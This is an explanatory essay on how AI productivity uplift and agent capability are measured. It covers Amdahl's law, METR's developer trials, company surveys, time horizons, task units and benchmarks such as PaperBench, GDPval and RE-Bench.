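Praise from users does not establish uplift. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* lists several reasons. New tools feel fast partly because they are new, and employees tend to praise a tool that management chose. Keen users may also have already been more productive. At one large IT organisation, developers who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot had been more active than their colleagues before it arrived. The baseline also matters, because a programmer without AI still has documentation, colleagues and time to think.

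### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows how much faster a whole job becomes when only one part of it speeds up:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*).

Here *f* is the share of the original working time that the AI affects, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time coding (*f* = 0.4), and an AI makes her coding eight times faster (*s* = 8). Coding now takes 5% of the old total and everything else still takes 60%, so the whole job takes 65% as long as before, which makes it about 1.5 times faster (1/0.65). Even if coding took no time, the job would be only about 1.7 times faster (1/0.6).

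*f* should be the share of time the AI saves, which can differ greatly from the share of code it writes. Suppose a program has 900 lines of boilerplate, which take an hour to type, and 100 lines of core logic, which take nine hours to work out. An AI that produces the boilerplate instantly writes 90% of the code but saves 10% of the time. The correct *f* is 0.1, which gives a speedup of 1.1, while using the code share of 0.9 would give a speedup of 10.

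*s* also has to account for the time spent writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. If this takes longer than writing the code by hand, *s* is less than 1 and the AI slows the job down.

### A trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. In it, 16 developers worked on large open-source projects that they had known for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, with equal probability. When allowed AI, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid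 the developers $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

Earlier field studies counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, all of which can rise without anyone getting more done. METR's developers defined their tasks before random assignment, so writing longer code or splitting work into smaller pull requests would not count as faster work.

| Source | Effect of allowing AI on the time a task takes |
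|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The measured effect comes from 246 tasks that took two hours on average. It is imprecise because there were so few developers, and its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. But even the low end is far from what the developers believed after weeks of using the tools. They predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, so their error was mostly in judging the AI's effect.

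The developers also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour a task was forecast to take when they could use AI. A manager who measured productivity by lines of code would have seen a large gain, even though the tasks were taking longer.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The developers knew their projects so well that the AI could add little, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output. They were also too optimistic about how much the AI would help. Using it was optional even when it was allowed, so a developer who knew exactly when it would help could have avoided most of the slowdown.

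Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to new projects or unfamiliar code. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and those with Copilot finished about 56% faster. Both results can be right, because a web server is a standard exercise that probably appears many times in an AI's training data, and writing one doesn't take years of experience with a particular project.

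### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

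METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially as METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, so some of the keenest AI users didn't take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, so METR's data would miss that tenfold speedup.

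The experiment had other problems. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. People who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. The overall speedup in the data is about 6%, and the correction raises it to 20% using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. This helps indicate how much selection might matter, but nobody has data on the tasks that developers withheld.

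METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and a design in which each developer uses AI for all tasks or none. That design would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would make recruitment harder and the estimate less precise. Selection bias will get worse as AI improves, because the people and tasks that gain most from it are the first to drop out of a trial.

### Faster coding, slower teams

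Field studies avoid the recruitment problem by using the records of projects that have already adopted AI. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* summarises a study by He and colleagues (2026) of 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor. Development sped up considerably at first, but the gain faded while the code remained more complex, so a four-week trial would have detected only the gain.

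In another study it summarises, by Xu and colleagues (2025), AI raised the output of less experienced developers. Senior developers had 6.5% more code to review, and their own productivity fell by 19%. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this because it assumes the rest of the work takes as long as before. A trial that timed only the less experienced developers would have shown an uplift but not the fall in senior developers' productivity.

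CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests for software teams, has data on 28 million runs. According to O'Reilly, the technology publisher, the volume of runs rose by 59%, but for the median team it fell by 7% on the main branch, the version of the code from which teams usually release. We would expect this if teams now write code faster than they can review and test it. But the comparison is over time and has no control group, so other changes in the industry may have contributed.

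### The old work or the new work?

The developers METR studied chose each task before they knew whether they could use AI. In ordinary work, people know they can use AI when they choose tasks, and they take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes three measures of uplift, which can differ greatly for the same person.

If a researcher who spends 40% of her time coding becomes eight times faster at it and still spends 40% of her time on it, she writes eight times as much code as before and does the same amount of everything else.

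| Measure | What it compares | Her uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | Time for her old work, without and with AI | 1.5 times |
| Uplift in value | Value of all her work, with and without AI | About 2.3 times |
| Uplift on new tasks | Time for her new work, without and with AI | 3.8 times |

The first figure again comes from Amdahl's law. The second, 2.3, depends on what the extra code is worth. It comes from a standard economic formula in which the value of her work rises by a factor of 8^0.4, so each further increase in code adds less than the one before. The third is how long her present work would take by hand, which is 60% of her time plus eight times the other 40%.

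METR argues that uplift in value normally lies between the other two. In its examples, that range is 33% to 50% when AI doubles the speed of half the work, and 67% to 200% when AI makes that half five times faster. In the invented paper on rereading, the researcher's uplift on new tasks was fivefold (30 hours instead of 150). Her uplift in value was probably smaller, because she would not have thought most of the experiments worth running by hand.

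*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the mathematics behind the three measures. The philosopher Toby Ord criticised its assumptions about how people value different mixes of work. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, Cunningham and Whitfill agreed that these assumptions were simplified but replied that the main conclusion holds under broader ones. A greater worry is that the ranking also requires people to know how much AI helps with each task, and the developers in METR's first trial did not know this.

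### Four times the output

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much output as they would have without any AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless".

Anthropic evidently chose that wording to exclude projects that people took on only because AI had made them easy. The wording only partly succeeds, because a project that somebody would have done anyway may now include a dashboard or an extra analysis that nobody would have made by hand. METR (2026) guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys do count such additions, which would bring their answers closer to uplift on new tasks. For the researcher in the table, uplift on new tasks was 3.8, while the value of her work rose by a factor of only 2.3.

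Anthropic thinks the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than fourfold, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or exactly what the question meant, and because METR has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

METR's survey of 349 technical workers, carried out between February and April 2026, asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may be unusual. Seven people claimed a tenfold or greater gain on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded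 that both had overstated their gains.

Kwa (2026), a personal analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, estimates uplift from the eightfold rise in code merged by Anthropic's engineers rather than from self-reports. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each line of code is as valuable as before, the same formula gives an uplift in value of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The uplift hardly depends on how useful extra code is without extra thinking. If extra code is of little use, researchers will move their time to other work. If they still produce eight times as much code, AI must have sped up coding enormously, which frees a lot of time for the other work. Across a wide range of assumptions, the uplift stays between about 2.75 and 2.9.

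The quality of the code matters more. Kwa lowers his central estimate to about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up important code less than unimportant code. If AI also takes nearly twice as many lines to do the same thing, the uplift falls to about 2. But his estimates assume that AI helps only with coding, which is surely too pessimistic.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimates that Anthropic's staff would have to work about 1.55 times as fast, at everything from coding to meetings, for the company to be equally happy without AI. He has little confidence in the exact number but believes that well-informed employees would also put it closer to 1.5 than to the 4 in the title.

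None of these figures measures how much faster AI improves, which also depends on computing power. In its system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic estimates that a fourfold uplift for its staff makes overall progress less than twice as fast. It thinks doubling the pace would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Greenblatt thinks about fivefold would be enough. This disagreement matters more than whether the poll's figure should have been three or four, because if the poll is right, Anthropic would already be close to doubling its pace under Greenblatt's assumptions.

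The system card also reports that, in the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, employees made several claims that it had independently produced a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic checked only claims of success, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

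### Work that nobody would have done

In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who supervised it estimated that a human would have needed four years. That is a little over one working day per fix, which is believable for slow work on other people's bugs. But Anthropic presents the fixes as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude, so no one would have worked four years on them.

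One can argue that the whole improvement from such work counts as uplift, because the errors would have remained without Claude.

The opposing argument is that Anthropic had good engineers, and would probably have already assigned one to fix these errors if doing so had been worth four years of that person's time. METR calls a job a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it easy, and its value is much lower than that of the time it would have taken by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the connections between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check.

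The first argument is right that the improvement is due to Claude, and the second is right that four years of labour is a poor measure of its value. Anthropic doesn't say how long the engineer spent on supervision, but suppose it was a month. If that was a sensible use of the engineer's time, the fixes were worth at least a month of other work. If the company had also been right not to assign anyone, they were worth less than four years of it, which leaves an upper bound 48 times the lower one.

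Even the upper limit is uncertain. The fixes' low priority shows that the engineers had something better to do, but at a fast-growing company that can be true even of very valuable work. Anthropic had also turned down fixes that would arrive over four years, and the same fixes are worth more if they arrive within a month.

People can also misjudge how useful a small task will be. The researcher in the invented paper might never have run the control her result depended on without the AI. Redoing a project's statistics as a check is a waste of time unless it finds a mistake.

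A better, more direct measure of the fixes' value would be their effect on API users. A thousandfold reduction in failures would matter a great deal if one request in 100 had been failing, but hardly at all if it had been one in ten million. Anthropic doesn't say how often requests were failing before the fixes.

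## Task size: how the choice of unit changes a capability claim

The 800 fixes that Claude made to Anthropic's API can count as 800 successful tasks or as one successful project that an engineer supervised. Both counts are correct, but they give very different impressions of what Claude can do alone. Labour economists faced the same problem a decade ago when they tried to estimate how many jobs computers could take over.

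### 47% of jobs, or 9%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. In a 2016 OECD working paper, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at 9%. Both teams called a job high-risk if its estimated probability of automation was above 70%.

Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand, marking one as automatable only if they were confident that computers could do all its tasks. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine features, such as how much dexterity, originality and persuasion an occupation requires. They used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Finally, they counted everyone who worked in an occupation with a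 probability above 70%.

Arntz and her colleagues started from the same probabilities but also used a survey in which individual workers described their tasks. They estimated how the probabilities related to those tasks and gave each worker a separate score. Separate scores matter because people with the same job title do different work. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping and accounting clerks a probability of 98%, yet only about a quarter of the clerks in the survey did their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact.

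Changing the unit can lower the number of people counted as high risk even if the average risk stays the same. Suppose an occupation employs 100 people and has a risk of 75%, which is above the high-risk threshold. If economists score the occupation as a whole, they count all 100 people as high risk. If they score each person, they might find 60 people at 65%, which is below the threshold, and 40 at 90%. The average is still 75%, but only 40 people count as high risk.

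In a 2017 follow-up, Arntz and her colleagues separated this effect from other differences between the studies. Using their own data, they found 38% of US jobs at high risk when they scored by occupation and 9% when they scored by worker. The choice of unit therefore explains most of the gap between 47% and 9%. The two teams hardly disagreed about what computers could do, since the second study reused the first one's expert labels.

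### How METR measures a time horizon

AI evaluators now mostly score tasks, and the best-known measure sorts them by length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon, which they calculate in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task while METR times them. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the influence of a few very slow people.
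2. An AI agent attempts each task several times (about eight in the original study).
3. METR converts every result into a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark is roughly what a human achieved.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve has the formula

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

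Here *t* is the task's length, and the fit determines *h* and β. If *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β controls how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer.

The original 170 tasks range from picking a shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds, to software and machine-learning projects that take many hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours.

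Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours a year after that. The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), and its full title ends "and are getting harder to measure".

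### What a horizon leaves uncertain

An agent with a 50% success rate might always pass half the tasks and always fail the rest, or it might have an even chance on each task. GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, fell between the two. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of completing a particular two-hour task may therefore be far from 50%.

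Long tasks are scarce, and their lengths are often guesses. Even after METR enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more (METR, 2026). This makes the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

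Reasonable corrections can also raise or lower the estimated horizons. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is much more secure than any single horizon.

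Equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty, which complicates the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

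The largest uncertainty may be whose time is measured. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a small set of METR's own software problems and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held for other work, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours would take someone who knows the project between 53 minutes and a little over three hours. METR therefore recommends treating its two-hour tasks as tasks that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

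### One agent, two headlines

A simpler model, which assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of human work, makes it easier to see how much the unit matters. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that this model roughly describes METR's data. Under the model, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*h*), where *h* is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success.

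For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the chance of completing a two-hour task is 0.5^(1/8), or about 92%. If a project consists of eight such tasks and fails if any one of them fails, the agent's chance of completing it is 0.92^8, or about 50%. A company could therefore truthfully say that its agent succeeds at 92% of tasks, and a critic could truthfully say that the same agent fails at half of all projects.

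The model is only an approximation. It implies that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was between a quarter and a sixth in METR's measurements. The table compares the model with METR's curve, assuming an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 98% | 95% |
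| 2 hours | 92% | 86% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 31% |

By METR's curve, an agent completes a single 16-hour task half the time, but it would complete all of eight unrelated two-hour tasks only 29% of the time (0.86 to the eighth power). One possible reason is that an agent can notice and repair its early mistakes during a long task. Multiplying the success rates of a project's parts can give the wrong rate for the whole project if the parts depend on one another.

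### Who splits up the project?

METR counts work as one task only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that you can understand only if you remember what you have already tried.

People often split such work up themselves and then credit the AI with completing the pieces. Suppose an agent working alone would complete a 16-hour project half the time. An engineer divides the project into eight two-hour steps, checks each result and reruns any step that failed. Under the constant-failure model, she needs fewer than nine runs on average to finish. The agent's success rate per step is still 92%, but the project now succeeds almost every time because of her planning and checking.

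This is the most optimistic case, since it assumes that failures are random. GPT-5's results suggest that many are not, and rerunning a step won't help if the agent always fails it. The engineer then has to find another way to divide the project, which may take more skill than carrying out any of the steps.

Working out which tasks a project contains can be a substantive contribution, as with the control in the invented paper. But measuring success per task means giving all the credit for that work to whoever carried out the tasks.

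### Equal weight for unequal tasks

Suppose a project has ten tasks. Nine are small repairs that take five minutes each, and the tenth is a design problem that takes 15 hours. An agent that makes all the repairs but can't solve the design problem has completed 90% of the tasks but less than 5% of the work by time. Weighting tasks by the time they take is usually better than counting them, but neither method measures importance.

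Near-duplicates cause a related problem, because an evaluator can raise or lower an average by adding more versions of one task. Kwa and colleagues group similar tasks into families and divide each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then has four times the weight of a single unrelated task instead of 16 times. This is a compromise, since nobody knows how many separate skills 16 similar tasks test.

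### Partial credit

Evaluators can give credit for parts of a task instead of scoring it all or nothing. OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) does this for replicating a whole research paper, one of the larger units in AI evaluation. An agent receives one of 20 machine-learning papers and must write the code from scratch, run the experiments and reproduce the results.

For each paper, OpenAI and the paper's authors wrote a tree of requirements. The top level is the whole replication, which is divided into the main results, then the parts of each result, and finally small requirements, of which there are 8,316 across the 20 papers. A language model marks each of these smallest requirements as pass or fail. Each higher level gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the average at the top is the overall score.

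At the benchmark's release in April 2025, the best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were pursuing machine-learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts. These scores are too old to show what current models can do, but readers of newer scores still need to know how the scoring tree produces them.

An agent can score 21% without replicating any of the papers, because it gets credit for partial work. Suppose a scoring tree gives half the credit for writing the code, a quarter for running it and a quarter for matching the published results. An agent that writes perfect code but never runs it gets 50% on every paper. Another agent that replicates half the papers completely and does nothing on the others also averages 50%. The second agent would be far more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether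 a published finding holds up.

Partial credit is valuable for tracking progress because it can show improvement long before any agent finishes a whole paper. METR's pass mark loses that information, since an agent that falls just short gets the same zero as one that does nothing. But it is a mistake to report an average score across parts of a task as the rate at which agents complete the whole task.

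### Only the tasks people delegate

Benchmarks at least fix the tasks in advance, but companies increasingly report how agents do on their staff's real work, where employees choose which tasks to give the agents.

In November 2026, OpenAI published such figures under the title *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main ones:

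| Tasks researchers gave to agents | Period | Completed without human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | August to mid-October | 25% |

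These are large improvements over seven months. However, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in the agents' abilities. The success rate could overstate the improvement if researchers have learned what agents are good at and stopped giving them hopeless tasks, or understate it if researchers trust a new model enough to give it harder ones.

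The mix of tasks affects the overall completion rate because the rates for different kinds of work are so far apart. If 80 of 100 tasks were monitoring and 20 were writing serving code, the agents would complete about 68% overall. If the numbers were reversed, the same agents would complete about 36%.

The 46% is also a share of only the tasks that researchers delegated, and OpenAI's figures don't show what share of all research tasks they delegated. If researchers had 100 tasks of two to four hours and gave 40 to agents, the agents would have completed about 18 of the 100. They might have completed some of the 60 they weren't given.

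News reports tend to drop these conditions. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, TechRadar summarised Udinmwen (2026) with the line that agents "now complete 46% of multi-hour research jobs". The line omits the fact that researchers had chosen the jobs. It also widens the category, because "multi-hour" includes six-hour jobs, for which the completion rate was 35%.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares internal company data with forecasts based on METR's measurements. At an 80% success rate, he finds that the forecast task lengths are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He concludes that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

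Naam is right that a benchmark horizon shouldn't be read as the length of a real assignment. But much of the gap could come from comparing different units. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas a researcher's request may depend on months of earlier work. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolations from models' scores on another index, so conversion error may explain part of the gap. His comparison is stronger evidence against forecasts that treat the two units as interchangeable than against METR's measurements.

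### Successes with help

OpenAI's November figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The success rates it reported two months earlier also included tasks where a person stepped in. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had involved at least one intervention.

Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and complete 60, 33 of them with human help. The success rate is 60% if successes with help count and 27% if they don't. A reader who took the 60% as a measure of autonomy would credit the agents with more than twice as many tasks as they completed alone.

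OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 60 of 100 tasks with clear outcomes succeeded and another 20 had unclear outcomes, the success rate across all 120 could be anywhere between 50% and 67%. Uncertain outcomes are probably more common in open-ended research than in routine repairs, so leaving them out may remove some of the most informative cases.

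Even an accurate count of interventions gives the same weight to telling an agent to continue after it has stopped too early as to telling it that its whole approach is wrong.

Anthropic uses a stricter definition of success for Claude Code, under which the agent must clearly do what the user wanted without needing corrections. It sorts sessions into four difficulty levels: trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. On open-ended tasks, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

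In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the incident. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. Claude took about two hours to do what Anthropic says would normally be two or three days of work. The engineer had identified the problem, but Claude worked out how to solve it, so this was more than routine assistance.

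The judge that decides whether a session succeeded is also a Claude model, so it might miss the same mistakes as the agent. Its verdict also can't reflect a bug that the engineer discovers a week later. A rise of 50 percentage points is too large to dismiss on those grounds, especially as Anthropic says its staff have been correcting Claude and taking over from it less and less often for a year. But the exact level of 76% deserves less confidence than the rise. Anthropic also warns that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations.

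Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 46% are not comparable, because Anthropic groups sessions by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI groups tasks by how long a person would need. If an engineer spreads one long task over several sessions, Anthropic's method could record several successes where OpenAI's would record one or none.

### Interns, researchers and teams

Companies also describe AI systems by comparing them to people in particular jobs. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of having an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

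In October, agents completed only 35% of delegated four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. The two statements are compatible, because the definition of an intern sets no success rate and allows human direction. A system that occasionally completes a three-day task, with someone correcting it along the way, could meet the definition.

The word "intern" suggests qualities that are not in OpenAI's definition. Human interns learn from week to week, ask about things that look wrong and sometimes have a better idea than their supervisor. Readers who know only the job title will assume these qualities from their experience of people, much as scoring by occupation assigned the same tasks to everyone with the same title.

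Role-sized units matter most in safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers say which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. The versions from 2025 used several sizes of unit for research automation:

| Developer | Unit | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A junior employee | AI could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
| OpenAI | An assistant for everyone | AI helps as much as giving each researcher a very good mid-career research engineer |
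| Google DeepMind | A team | AI could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost |

Anthropic's threshold requires an AI to "fully automate" the role of an entry-level researcher. An AI that does 95% of the role's tasks has not met it if the rest still need a person, although the company might already be working very differently. OpenAI's threshold is for uplift and doesn't require the AI to replace anyone, so a company could reach it while all its researchers were still busy.

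Roles also change once AI is available. If agents take over running experiments, an entry-level researcher may spend the day checking their results. The AI then has to automate a different job from the one the threshold was based on, and the threshold could move further away each time the AI gets close to it. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly avoided this by comparing researchers with their productivity in 2024. Its highest level also included a threshold for results, a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. This threshold is harder to reinterpret, but a company may only be able to confirm the improvement after it has happened.

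### Whole projects and single tasks

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 show how much results can vary when evaluators choose different units of paid work. OpenAI's GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a nursing plan. The agent gets the instructions and any reference files, and experts compare its output with a professional's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, contains 240 complete freelance projects, including product designs, animations and architectural plans. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as the finished job.

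| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One specified task with its files | One complete freelance project |
| Typical human time | About 7 hours on average | About 11.5 hours (median), 29 on average |
| What counts as a success | Experts prefer the AI's work or rate it equal | A client would accept the AI's work |
| GPT-5's score at launch | About 39% | 1.7% |
| Best score at launch | About 48% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

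A reader in autumn 2025 could have concluded from GDPval that AI was close to matching professionals, or from the Remote Labor Index that it could do almost none of their work. By March 2026, OpenAI had reported 83% on GDPval for GPT-5.4. These scores are old, and current models probably do considerably better on both benchmarks.

The size of the unit can't explain the whole difference. The average project is about four times as long as the average GDPval task, and under the constant-failure model, a 39% success rate on a seven-hour task would fall to about 2% on a 29-hour one. That is close to the actual 1.7%, but probably by coincidence, because the freelance projects involve far more video, audio and three-dimensional design, which were weak areas for language models at any task length. A project may also need several files that are consistent with one another, so one corrupted file can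 make an otherwise good submission worthless to the client.

The Remote Labor Index also ranks agents by comparing their submissions with one another, and newer models were steadily improving on that scale even while nearly all their projects failed. The acceptance rate is more useful to a company deciding whether to replace a freelancer, but the ranking is more useful for early warning of rapid progress, because the acceptance rate may stay close to zero until agents can do every part of a project, and then rise quickly.

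Changing the time allowed for a task can even reverse a ranking. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same seven machine-learning engineering problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. But the 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, and only the best one counted. For the humans, that could mean four experts working eight hours each, so the result doesn't show what one person would have achieved in 32 hours on the same problem.

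## Research judgement: measuring the choice of what to do

The agents and experts in RE-Bench all received the same seven problems, so their scores could not measure skill at choosing a problem. Research judgement includes that choice, along with smaller decisions such as which experiment to run next, whether to believe its result and when to give up on an approach. Someone can be excellent at solving problems or running experiments that other people devised and still have poor research judgement.

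Anthropic describes how its employees' work changes as they gain experience. A new employee gets a specific task, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and must work out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

AI has become much better at reaching goals that somebody else has set. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic set the task, so Claude didn't have to decide whether the code was worth speeding up.

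*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* says that human scientists are still better at identifying "questions that are important rather than merely tractable." Importance is hard to score because it can take years to become clear. Evaluators have had more success scoring smaller research choices.

### The next-step test

Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments where the researcher took a detour that set the session back before it recovered. Anthropic then showed various Claude models only the work before the detour and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

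The judge preferred the step proposed by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the step proposed by Mythos Preview 64% of the time. When Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time.

The 64% comes only from moments where the researcher chose badly, so it doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic says that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison. If a researcher and a model with equally good judgement each choose well 70% of the time, independently of each other, and a coin toss decides between equally good steps, the model will win 85% of the moments where the researcher chose badly and 35% of those where the researcher chose well. A score of 50% wouldn't indicate equal judgement in either group.

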